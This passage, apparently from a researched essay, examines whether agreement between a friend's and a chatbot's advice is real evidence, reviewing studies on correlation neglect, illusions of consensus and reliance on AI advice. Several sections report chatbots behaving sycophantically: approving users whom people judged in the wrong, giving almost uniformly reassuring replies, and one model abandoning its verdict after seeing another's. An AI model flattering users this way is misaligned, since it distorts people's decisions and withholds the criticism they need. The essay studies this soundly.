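The disagreements often disappeared once the models saw each other's answers. In the debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude, Claude changed its first verdict on 28% of the posts and GPT-4.1 on 3%. They ended up agreeing on all but 9%. If Ruth shows a second chatbot what the first one wrote, she may lose a useful disagreement.

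Models also fail to reproduce the range of human opinion. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave each model 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, asking about each one as many times as people had judged it. They compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of the model's answers that did. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the two shares differed by about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's models, which often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

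One person asked 30 times would also give much the same verdict each time, so a mixed panel of models is a fairer comparison with a crowd. The panel did only slightly better, with a gap of about 30 points. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of those the models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35%. A second chatbot may therefore be less likely than a second person to raise something Ruth hasn't considered.

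The study closest to Ruth's situation, *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026), compares how advisors approach a problem. It uses 1,280 situations from Reddit forums, with replies from humans and from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model sorted the replies into five types, according to how comforting they were and whether they helped the person think realistically and decide for themselves. Between 91% and 99.8% of each model's replies were of one type, reassuring but still realistic, compared with 46% of the human replies. Using a different model to sort the replies changed the size of this gap but not its direction.

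A reassuring reply can still advise Ruth to wait, so this doesn't show that the three models gave the same verdicts. More variety also isn't always an improvement. When Kumar and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the human replies, its approach became as varied as people's, but much of its criticism turned cynical. People with experience of giving advice ranked the imitations above the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time. However, many more of the human replies challenged the person, and someone who asks three chatbots may never get such a reply.

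### Friends who pass on AI advice

Ruth's friends also give her homogenized advice if they get their opinions from chatbots. Even if Helen doesn't paste Ruth's message into a chatbot, she might repeat advice that one gave her about her own career last year. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

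There is some evidence that people pass on what chatbots tell them. In an experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked with a chatbot about a dilemma and then wrote advice about it. Their advice shared more words with their own chatbot's messages than with a matched set of other messages. But the advice did not become detectably more alike across participants, because each chatbot's influence was specific to the conversation. A friend's advice can therefore repeat a chatbot's points even when people's advice is no more alike overall.

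AI-written text can also pass for the opinions of strangers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers for comparison, but left the answers out because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Those workers had a reason to save time that people on advice forums may not have. Still, if Ruth looked for strangers' opinions online, she couldn't be sure that they came from people.

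None of this shows how often friends consult a chatbot before giving advice, and the answer matters. Suppose again that Helen approves 90% of good plans and 60% of bad ones when she thinks for herself, and that the chatbot approves 80% and 50%. Suppose also that the two are otherwise independent, but that some friends simply repeat a chatbot's verdict, which Ruth's own chatbot would always share. If Ruth starts at 50% and can't tell which kind of friend she has, two approvals should leave her this confident:

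| Friends who repeat a chatbot's verdict | Ruth's confidence after two approvals |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% |
| Half | 66% |
| All | 62% |

If the habit is rare, Ruth can almost ignore it. If every friend did this, Helen's approval would add nothing to the chatbot's.

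## How people count sources that agree

When Helen's and the chatbot's opinions share a cause, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but it misleads Ruth only if she doesn't allow for this. Researchers call that failure correlation neglect. It means treating sources that share information or bias as if they were independent, and so counting the shared part twice. Most experiments on it use computer-generated numbers, news articles or strangers' guesses, and their results conflict. In some, people are as impressed by one source repeated several times as by several separate sources, while in others they discount the repetition almost completely.

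### Counting one number several times

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to guess how many items an imaginary container held, and paid them more for closer guesses. Four computers, A to D, each gave an estimate that could be too high or too low but was right on average. All four were equally reliable, so the best guess was the average of their estimates.

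In one round, the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw exactly these numbers. The other group saw A's 12 and the reports of three "intermediaries", programs that each averaged A's estimate with one of the other three:

| Source | Uncorrelated group saw | Correlated group saw |
|---|---|---|
| Computer A | 12 | 12 |
| Intermediary 1 | 9 | (12 + 9) ÷ 2 = 10.5 |
| Intermediary 2 | 10 | (12 + 10) ÷ 2 = 11 |
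| Intermediary 3 | 0 | (12 + 0) ÷ 2 = 6 |
| Average of the numbers shown | 7.75 | 9.875 |

Both groups had the same information. Someone in the correlated group could recover B's estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, do the same for C and D, and average the four original estimates to get 7.75. Simply averaging the numbers on the screen would give 9.875, because A's estimate is part of all four and so gets a weight of five-eighths instead of a quarter.

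Enke and Zimmermann's instructions explained what the intermediaries did, and participants had to calculate some of the intermediaries' reports correctly before they could start. Even so, the median guess in this round was 9.1 in the correlated group and 8 in the other. The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds, in the direction expected from double-counting. The correlated group earned about €2.70 less for accuracy, a large difference given that the average across both groups was around €5.60.

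A number called χ measures how far each person neglected the overlap:

guess = correct average + χ × ⅜ × (A's estimate − average of the other three)

χ is 0 for a person who fully corrects for the overlap and 1 for a person who ignores it. In the example, the difference in brackets is 12 − 6.33 = 5.67, and three-eighths of that is 2.125, the gap between 7.75 and 9.875. In Enke and Zimmermann's appendix, the median χ was 0.68 in the correlated group and 0.05 in the other. Two variants of the correlated task with slightly different procedures gave medians of 0.39 and 0.24, so the size of the error depends considerably on the details of the procedure.

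The median also doesn't show that most people either corrected for nearly all of the overlap or ignored nearly all of it. People with better school grades and higher scores on a reasoning test tended to ignore less of the overlap. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the task but didn't improve their guesses, which suggests that laziness wasn't the main problem.

Enke and Zimmermann next made the overlap easier to see by using only two computers and one intermediary, and the neglect disappeared. But this version was very easy because the intermediary's report was the right answer. When three intermediaries passed on the same two estimates in different mixtures, neglect (χ) rose by 0.34 on average, even though people could still have solved the problem by copying one number.

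In another version, participants had five rounds with overlap and five without, and were told to pay attention to which were which. This lowered χ by 0.25 on average, and the great majority gave roughly the right answer. Telling people to think carefully about what the intermediaries did had a similar effect. Evidently, most people could do the arithmetic once they noticed there was something to correct.

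Ruth's problem is harder than the easy version, even though she has only two advisors. Participants knew A's estimate and could subtract it, but Ruth can't subtract the influence of her own account because she doesn't know what Helen would have said after a fairer one.

The errors also have different effects. A's estimate was too high in some rounds and too low in others, so double-counting it made guesses swing too far, but not consistently in one direction. When advisors are all inclined to be kind, that kindness always skews their advice toward "go for it".

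### Advice chosen to match one's own view

Enke and Zimmermann measured people's guesses but not how sure they were. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, also measured confidence. Their experiment is the closest laboratory match to polite advisors, because the participant's opinion determined what the advisors appeared to think.

Participants estimated the calories in portions of food, such as a cup of yogurt or a bowl of cooked rice, and rated their confidence. They then saw three other people's estimates and could revise their own. Finally, they rated their confidence again and decided whether to bet on the accuracy of their answer. They knew accurate judgments would earn a bonus.

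The advisors' estimates came from a pool of 100 made by participants in a previous study. On half of the trials, participants read on the screen that the three estimates were drawn at random from this pool. On the other half, they read that the three came from the estimates closest to their own first estimate. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes the description of this design and the main results.

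Advice selected for its closeness made participants more confident, while random advice did not. They bet on their answers 58% of the time after the selected advice and 42% after the random advice. Yet their answers were more accurate after the random advice.

In an invented example, a participant guesses that a bowl of rice has 350 calories, when it has 200. Three random strangers say 150, 220 and 300. Their disagreement is unsettling, but all three are below 350, so a sensible participant would lower the guess. The three estimates closest to the guess might be 340, 350 and 365, which are reassuring and give no reason to change it. But in a pool of 100 estimates, three will be close to almost any plausible first guess, right or wrong. By Barnett's test, such agreement adds nothing, because anyone could have predicted it.

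In a 2008 conference abstract on the same research, Yaniv and colleagues say that participants were more confident in their less accurate estimates even though they knew how the opinions had been sampled. Seeing both kinds of trial evidently didn't correct their confidence, whereas alternating between two kinds of round helped Enke and Zimmermann's participants. One possible reason for the difference is that Enke and Zimmermann's participants had practised working out the intermediaries' reports, so they knew what a correction would involve.

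The advisors in the calorie experiment gave honest estimates without knowing who would read them, and the agreement came entirely from the selection. Polite advisors, by contrast, produce agreement by changing what they say. The effect on the person asking can be the same, because in both cases the advice ends up close to their own view whether or not that view is right.

Ruth's situation is worse in that she sees no on-screen notice that the answers depend on what she hoped to hear. But she probably knows that friends tend to be encouraging, which gives her some reason for doubt. In that respect she may be better off than the participants, who had no reason to suspect that the advisors were conspiring, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel noted in an online discussion of their paper *Exploiting the wisdom of others*.

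In another calorie task from the paper, participants who could form their own estimate before seeing other people's did worse than those who couldn't, because they stuck to it. People can therefore make too little use of advice in general and still be too reassured by advice that agrees with them. Ruth had more or less decided before she spoke to anyone, so she might have given too much weight to two approvals and too little to any objection from Helen.

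### Several reports from one expert

In the calorie task, the advisors shared no source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people notice when several reports rest on one expert.

In the first experiment, 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy and then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic article.

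If people counted experts, the second group's ratings would have matched the third's. In fact, they were 13 points higher and almost equal to the first group's. Three further experiments used the same design with different materials or instructions:

| Claim and reports | Increase with four sources | Increase with one source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy, news articles | 15 points | 13 points |
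| A Swedish tax policy, student essays | 12 points | 11 points |
| Japan's economy, with a question about the sources before the rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| A bear at a local school, news articles | 23 points | 4 points |

The increases are relative to people who read one report on each side. In the first three rows, the two kinds of agreement did not differ significantly. Participants were good at picking out the names they had read, and the pattern remained among those who identified every source correctly, so forgetting the sources doesn't explain it.

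People may fail to discount a repeated source even when they consider different sources more believable. In a further experiment, Yousif and colleagues asked participants about repeated sources before showing them the articles on Japan. Half said that articles citing different sources would be more believable, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred a single source. Among those who preferred different sources, ratings rose by 20 points with four experts and by 14 with one. This difference wasn't significant either, but each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest amount of discounting.

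The result was very different in the bear case, where people gave repeated reports little weight when one student was the only source for all of them. So people don't always just count reports.

### Good reasons to trust a repeated source

Readers of the articles on Japan may have had a sensible reason to be impressed. If four journalists all turn to the same economist, that economist may be unusually good. Coady makes this point about followers who can judge a source but not the claim itself. Yousif and colleagues used student essays in their second experiment because readers would not expect students to have checked the claims, though the researchers grant that students might still have picked the most persuasive source.

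Some participants do reason this way. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, describe earlier studies in which people wrote that an often-cited source seemed especially credible. But this reasoning can't justify the whole effect unless the people citing the source have some ability to judge it.

In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) propose another explanation, that the illusion arises when people are unsure whether the original sources are independent. For example, four economists might all rely on the same government statistics, in which case their agreement is not much better evidence than one economist's view. In three experiments, they found the illusion when the relationship between the sources was ambiguous. People found independent sources more persuasive only when the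 materials strongly emphasised their independence.

This could explain why people treated four experts and one expert alike, but it doesn't by itself explain why one expert cited four times was more convincing than one cited once. In the tax experiment, every essay in favour contained the same six facts, so readers of four essays learned no more about the policy than readers of one.

The number of repetitions also matters. Connor Desai and colleagues showed 132 people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. Everyone first saw one post for the crops and one against. They then saw nine more in favour, three at a time, which cited either a new expert each time or the same one throughout. Confidence rose in both groups after the first three, then kept rising for people who saw new experts but levelled off for those who saw the same one. A second experiment, with posts against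 the crops, gave a similar result.

This looks like the opposite of what Enke and Zimmermann found, since their participants neglected the overlap more when there were more messages. Extra messages probably made the overlap harder to untangle in their study but easier to notice in this one, where the same name kept appearing. Ruth hears only two opinions, and neither comes with a name that would alert her to an overlap.

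### When people notice shared evidence

People do better when they can see exactly what evidence the others had. *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum, 2018) used two urns. Five-sixths of the balls in the red urn are red and the rest are blue, and the blue urn has the reverse. An experimenter secretly empties one urn into a bag. Three people look at balls from the bag and say the balls came from the red urn. The participant then sees a blue ball.

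Each red ball multiplies the odds in favour of the red urn by 5, and each blue ball divides them by 5. If the odds start at 1 to 1 and the three people always name the likelier urn, the right answer depends on what they saw and heard:

- **Three separate balls, no contact.** The odds are 5 × 5 × 5 ÷ 5, or 25 to 1, which is 96%.
- **Three separate balls, but each person hears the earlier answers.** After two people have said "red", the third should say it whatever the colour of her own ball, so her answer adds nothing. The odds are 5 × 5 ÷ 5, or 5 to 1, which is 83%. (This assumes that the second person goes by her own ball if the evidence is evenly balanced.)
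- **One ball that all three look at.** The odds are 5 ÷ 5, or 1 to 1, which is 50%.

In the first two experiments, people accounted for the shared ball but possibly not for the shared answers. In the third, which Whalen and colleagues designed so that the correct responses differed more, people accounted for both. The shared ball resembles Ruth's one-sided account, and the shared answers resemble her telling the chatbot what Helen said. These results suggest that the second kind of dependence may be easier to miss.

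Mercier and Miton, in *Utilizing simple cues to informational dependency*, also found that people can discount opinions that come from the same source. They argue that people respond well to signs of dependence that were common and reliable during human evolution, as long as the signs are presented simply. In one scenario, three friends say a restaurant isn't good. Participants gave the friends' opinions less weight if all three added that Peter had told them it was disappointing.

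Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy (2020), in *Social influence and informational independence*, point out a problem with this comparison. When the friends don't mention Peter, a reader may assume that they have eaten at the restaurant. People might therefore be discounting hearsay in general, not discounting it because it all came from one person.

Sulik and colleagues showed 200 people five cartoon residents of a town who got all their information from television. Participants estimated a candidate's chance of becoming mayor, saw the residents' opinions and estimated again. Four of the five residents watched the same channel in one case, and only two did in the other. Participants moved toward the residents' opinions by almost the same proportion in both cases, with a difference of 0.01 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.04. It also made no difference whether the residents had chosen the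 channel they trusted most or received one at random, which counts against the idea that people see a shared source as a sign of quality.

It isn't enough for people to be able to see the connection between sources. They went wrong even though the shared channel was in plain view, and so did Yaniv's participants, who had read how the advice was selected, and Yousif's, who remembered the expert's name. People discounted agreement most reliably when the extra sources obviously had no evidence of their own. If one student saw the bear, four newspaper reports still describe one sighting, and three people who look at one ball have seen only one ball. An economist's forecast is less clear-cut, because a journalist who repeats it might also have thought about it. The case of the voters is similar, because they watch one channel but still have their own views about a candidate.

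This explanation fits most of the results, but no experiment varied all the relevant features. The bear scenario, for instance, differed from the articles on Japan both in how easily a witness could know the truth and in how clearly the reports depended on one person.

### Whether people would notice shared politeness

Shared politeness is probably closer to the cases that people miss, though none of these experiments tested it. When Helen and the chatbot both soften their advice, Ruth has no obvious shared source to notice, such as a single ball or a common expert. Each seems to have considered her plan separately, and they may even give different reasons. But both are responding to her eagerness, which she may not realise she has shown.

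Her one-sided account should be easier to spot. Ruth knows she told both advisors the same story, much as the participants in the urn experiment knew that everyone had looked at one ball. But she may think of her story simply as the facts about the job, and then it won't occur to her that it could mislead them both.

Most of these experiments concern shared information, but Mercier and Miton also studied something closer to a shared bias and found some evidence that people do allow for dependence. Participants did so consistently when the members of a group had the same motivation, but not when the members had similar cognitive traits. Mercier and Miton's explanation is that differences in motivation probably mattered more during human evolution.

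Helen's wish to be kind is a familiar motive, so Ruth might discount the approval of several friends who all want to please her. A chatbot's leniency comes from its training, and she may see it more as a way of thinking than a motive. If so, it falls into the category that people overlooked. Even if she recognised the chatbot's leniency, she would still have to realise that Helen and the chatbot tend to be lenient about the same plans.

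An experiment would settle this if it used two advisors who each had some evidence of their own and both leaned toward whatever the participant seemed to want. Researchers could adapt Whalen's urns for it. Participants would say which urn they hoped for, and the advisors would sometimes name that urn regardless of which ball they had drawn. The advisors would do this on the same rounds in one condition and on different rounds in the other. Suppose both advisors named the urn a participant hoped for. With the approval rates from Ruth's example, participants who understood the difference between the conditions would be 61% confident in the first and 69% confident in the second, while those who missed it would be equally confident in both.

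## Whether people treat AI advice as independent

How confident Ruth feels after two approvals depends partly on how she sees the chatbot. She knows that Helen is fond of her and may have approved out of kindness. If she sees the chatbot as a neutral third party, she will treat its approval as a check on Helen's and may become far too confident. But if she thinks chatbots agree with everybody, she will give its approval very little weight.

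### Whether flattering replies seem objective

Cheng and colleagues tested how approving replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined they had written a post from r/AmITheAsshole. Reddit's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had approved of what the writer did. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or didn't.

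Participants often described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They called approving and disapproving chatbots objective at the same rate, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a news report on the research. This may be because the chatbots rarely told people outright that they were right. For example, someone asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The chatbot replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. This reply is as approving as Helen's "go for it", but it sounds more like analysis.

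People may be able to tell the difference despite the equal ratings, because each participant in the live chats used only one kind of chatbot and couldn't compare. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one approving, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which they would most want to keep talking to. About 55% chose the approving one, and they were especially likely to say it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say theirs gave the most objective advice. Some people evidently notice a difference in objectivity when they can compare styles, but Ruth normally sees only one reply.

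An objective advisor also isn't necessarily independent. Ruth could be right that the chatbot has nothing to gain from her decision but wrong to treat it as a check on Helen, because it knows only what she typed. People who call a chatbot objective may mean only that it has no stake in the outcome.

### How much approval changes people's minds

In all three of Cheng's experiments, people who received approval felt more in the right than those who received disapproval, and they were less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences below are in points on a seven-point scale:

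| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.0 | −0.5 |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproval.

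These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from approval making people surer and how much from disapproval making them less sure. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot for comparison and found weaker effects. In an experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. In a separate three-week study, people felt more certain of their views with a sycophantic chatbot than with a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than with a neutral one.

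So the main harm to Ruth may come from the lack of criticism. A flattering reply might leave her about as sure as a neutral one, whereas a critical reply would make her think again. But comparing flattering replies with neutral ones could understate the effect of flattery, because Cheng's team found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a second AI remove any approving language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

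The experiment with labels is the most direct evidence on whether people treat a chatbot as more neutral than a person. In it, 801 people read the same AI-written replies, but some were told that another person had written them and others that an AI had. The label made no significant difference to how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The AI label should have made approval more persuasive if people considered an AI especially impartial, and less persuasive if they dismissed its approval as flattery.

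People did trust the advisor more when it was labeled human, and they rated its replies more highly and were more willing to ask again. So Ruth could sincerely say that she trusts Helen more than any chatbot and still be swayed just as much by the chatbot's approval. The experiment doesn't settle how she would compare the two, though, because the supposed human was a stranger with no known reason to be kind.

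Cheng and colleagues also found that approval had a larger effect on people who considered the advisor more objective. This may be because apparent neutrality makes flattery more convincing. But the researchers did not control how objective the advisor seemed. They asked participants to judge this after reading the advisor's reply, and someone who finds a reply convincing will probably also call its author objective.

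### Counting one's own evidence twice

People can neglect correlation even with a single advisor, because they combine the advice with what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who receives an AI recommendation that already accounts for the patient's test results. If the doctor doesn't realise this and adjusts the recommendation in light of the same results, the doctor counts them twice.

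In a 2023 study, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions to radiologists. Although radiologists interpret evidence for a living, they reportedly treated the predictions as independent of their own information when both drew on shared evidence, and in some circumstances the AI's help made their diagnoses worse.

Ruth could make the same mistake more than once. She already believed in the product when she described it to Helen and the chatbot. If both then mention the product as a reason to go, she may feel that three independent sources support it, when all the evidence is her own impression.

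The same six researchers develop the idea in a later paper. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person who must choose between two answers after seeing an AI's advice. The evidence consists of separate clues. The person has some of them, the AI has some, and they may have some in common. Three numbers describe the situation:

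- **Overlap** is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.
- **Awareness** is how much of that overlap the person recognises, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it.
- **Trust** is the weight the person puts on the AI's evidence, compared with what they should put on it given the overlap they recognise. At 1 they don't discount it at all.

The model measures evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Suppose the person and the AI have equally strong evidence. A rational person, with awareness and trust both at 1, then gives each side's evidence the weight

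1 ÷ (1 + overlap)

In terms of likelihood ratios, this means raising each ratio to that power before multiplying. If Ruth starts at 50%, and her own knowledge and the chatbot's advice each have a ratio of 4, the results are:

| Overlap | Weight on each | Combined ratio | Justified confidence | Confidence if she ignores the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 6.3 | 86% | 94% |
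| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 80% | 94% |

When the overlap is complete, the chatbot has the same clues as Ruth, so she should be no more confident than before she asked. Someone who ignores the overlap is 94% confident in every row.

The formula assumes that Ruth can tell how strongly the chatbot's evidence favours the plan but not which clues are behind it. If she could see the clues, she could leave out the ones she already had. A chatbot that gives its reasons makes this partly possible, provided she recognises her own points when the chatbot rewords them.

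### How distrust can offset double counting

A person who ignores the overlap may still end up with the right confidence if they also distrust the AI. Suppose the overlap is 0.5 and Ruth has no idea of it, but she is wary of chatbots and gives the advice a third of its full weight. Her combined ratio is then 4 × 4^(1/3), or 6.3, which is what the table says it should be. When the two sides' evidence is equally strong and points the same way, the two errors cancel exactly if

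trust = (1 − overlap) ÷ (1 + overlap)

So a vague feeling that chatbots aren't worth much could be enough to keep people from being misled by agreement, even if they don't understand why it is weak evidence.

The errors no longer cancel when the chatbot disagrees. Suppose it advises "don't", with a ratio of 1/4, against the ratio of 4 from Ruth's own knowledge. The two are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so she should end up at 50%. But with her trust at one third, her combined ratio is 4 × (1/4)^(1/3), or about 2.5, and she stays 72% confident. The distrust that protected her from false reassurance now makes her give too little weight to an objection, which is the more informative reply from a lenient advisor.

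Kong and colleagues prove that an AI's advice can make people less accurate than they would be alone. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, this can happen only if the AI's evidence is relatively weak and the overlap exceeds 1 − trust ÷ 2, which is 50% at full trust and 75% at half trust. With 90% overlap and full trust, the advice reduces accuracy unless the AI has at least 80% as much evidence as the person. At half trust, the threshold is 60%. Distrust therefore helps when a weak AI mostly repeats what people know, but it leads people to underuse a strong AI's advice.

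Kong and colleagues estimated trust and awareness from real behaviour using ChatBench, a set of experiments in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions about maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, then saw a reply from GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

The AI's help raised workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%, but they gave its evidence only a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved (0.285). GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time, compared with 85% for workers who had its help. When GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, workers accepted it in about 70% of cases. A rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right would have accepted it in about 92%.

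The data provide much less evidence about whether workers were aware of the overlap, because the overlap was small. Kong and colleagues put it at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. With so little shared evidence, workers who understood the overlap would answer almost the same way as workers who had never thought about it. The estimates rule out complete neglect but are compatible with a wide range of awareness.

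Ruth's overlap is probably much larger. The ChatBench questions were worded the same for everybody and weren't written to get a particular answer, whereas everything the chatbot knows about the start-up came from Ruth. If she trusted the chatbot as much as the ChatBench workers did, ignored the overlap, and the chatbot's evidence was as strong as hers, her errors would cancel at an overlap of about 56%. If the overlap were larger, she would be too sure after the chatbot agreed with her, and if it were smaller, she would not be sure enough. But trust measured on maths and physics questions may not carry over to careers, where people can't check the chatbot's reasoning line by line.

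### One human opinion and one AI opinion

Unlike the ChatBench workers, who combined an AI's view with their own, Ruth has to combine it with somebody else's. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied people who received advice from both an AI and a human. Online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some also saw the judgment of another worker, who had read the review without seeing the AI's answer.

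In the first experiment, with 428 people, Lu and colleagues estimated how the other worker's opinion affected people's willingness to follow the AI. Their estimates imply these rates for a typical participant and review:

| Second opinion | Follows AI when it is right | Follows AI when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Other worker agrees with AI | 83–84% | 64–71% |
| Other worker disagrees with AI | 67–73% | 49–59% |

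The ranges cover three groups of other workers, who differed in how often they agreed with the AI.

Participants didn't follow the AI more when another person agreed with it, although they should have if they overcounted agreement. When the AI was wrong, those who saw another person agree with it followed it significantly less than people who had no second opinion. Perhaps seeing the AI contradicted on some reviews made participants warier of it on all of them. Also, when the AI was right, people without a second opinion already followed it so often that there was little room for an increase.

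Participants' confidence doesn't suggest overcounting either. Participants whose second opinions mostly disagreed with the AI were more confident in their correct answers than participants who had no second opinion. Lu and colleagues found no such increase when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. These averages include both reviews on which the advisors agreed and reviews on which they disagreed, so they are only indirect evidence about agreement.

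In a second experiment, with 516 people, some participants read that the second opinion came from another worker, and others read that it came from another AI with a different algorithm. The stated source had no significant effect on how much they relied on the first AI. If people believed that a human and an AI check each other better than two AIs do, the source should have mattered.

This is the best evidence against the fourth premise, but film reviews differ from Ruth's question in ways that probably matter. Participants could read the review and form their own view, while Ruth can't look up how the start-up will turn out. The participants also didn't start out wanting a review to be positive. Someone who wants to hear "yes" may examine two approvals less carefully than someone who only wants to label a text correctly.

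Participants also weren't good at judging whom to listen to. The workers who agreed with the AI least did so on only 30% of reviews. Since the AI was right on 75% of the reviews, these workers can't have been right on more than 55%. Yet their disagreement reduced participants' reliance on the AI about as much as other workers' disagreement did. Participants may have had no way of knowing how bad this advice was, but Ruth doesn't know Helen's record on start-ups either.

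### When several AIs agree

People are more impressed by agreement among several AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to see a partner again. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors with short explanations, and answered again. Each advisor was right 70% of the time.

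With three advisors, people relied on the majority much more when it was unanimous:

| Prediction | Changed their answer to match the majority (unanimous / split) | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority (unanimous / split) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% / 44% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% / 28% | 42% / 75% |
| Speed dating | 63% / 35% | 32% / 65% |

People's confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale after unanimous advice and fell by about 0.2 after split advice. Unanimous advice also led them to abandon more of their correct answers.

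Some of this extra reliance was sensible. The unanimous panels were right more often, and anyone who follows a usually reliable source will sometimes abandon a correct answer of their own. Starting from even odds, unanimity among three independent advisors of this quality would justify about 93% confidence. The real advisors were simple programs trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement justified less confidence than that. Tsuchiya and Baba did not work out how much reliance was justified, so although their results show that people find agreement persuasive, they don't establish that people give it too much weight.

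The number of advisors mattered less than whether they all agreed. People changed their answers after unanimous advice from five advisors in 88%, 67% and 65% of cases, not much more often than after unanimous advice from three. Larger panels did not consistently increase reliance overall. But a single dissenter among five cut the share who changed their answer from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating. Ruth's two advisors agree with each other. If people respond mainly to the absence of dissent, a third or fourth approval wouldn't add much to the false confidence the second has already given her.

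In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed claims of fact and questions of value in a group chat with three AI agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, two supported the participant and one dissented. The third began the same way, but the two supporters then switched to the dissenter's position one after the other.

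On factual claims, unanimous opposition changed people's opinions fastest and raised their confidence earlier than a lone dissenter did. When the supporters changed sides one by one, confidence rose later but ended higher than with the lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the agents have learned nothing new. On questions of value, which are closer to Ruth's, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

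Some participants dismissed the agents who supported them as "yes-men" and regarded the dissenter as more independent. Someone who understood leniency would reason this way, and it shows that people can apply the idea to AI without instruction. However, these participants could compare the supporters with a dissenter. Ruth hears only approval, so she would have to become suspicious with nothing to prompt her.

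Tsuchiya and Baba describe their results as a counterexample to the claim that people don't see agreement among AIs as a sign of reliability at all. They attribute this claim to *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), but that study supports it only weakly. Song and colleagues had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. They presented the same arguments in every condition, so participants in the larger groups heard from more agents without hearing any additional arguments.

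Afterwards, people answered questions about how much the agents' opinions had influenced their decision. The answers did not differ significantly between groups, and Song and colleagues concluded that people hadn't treated agreement as evidence of accuracy. But each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers suggest, based on earlier research into how the public thinks of AI, that people see several AI agents as one system repeating itself, but they did not test this.

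Participants' behavior also suggests that they did not ignore the repetition. When three agents opposed them, they moved half a point on a six-point scale towards the agents' view. People who heard the same arguments from one agent moved slightly the other way. Five agents did not have a significantly larger effect than one. Song and colleagues think five may have seemed pushy enough to provoke resistance.

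People who faced more agents reported more pressure to agree. One compared the agents to a "high school clique". This pressure could explain why people changed their opinions even if nobody thought three agents were better informed than one. It is less likely to explain Ruth's confidence, because both of her advisors agree with her and she has no group to give in to.

Among people whose agents took their side, opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents and 0.13 with three. Neither group differed significantly from people with a single agent, whose opinions became more extreme by 0.25 points. Ruth's situation is most like this one, where the agents take the person's side, but the results don't show whether having more agents on their side makes people surer.

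### When people never ask the friend

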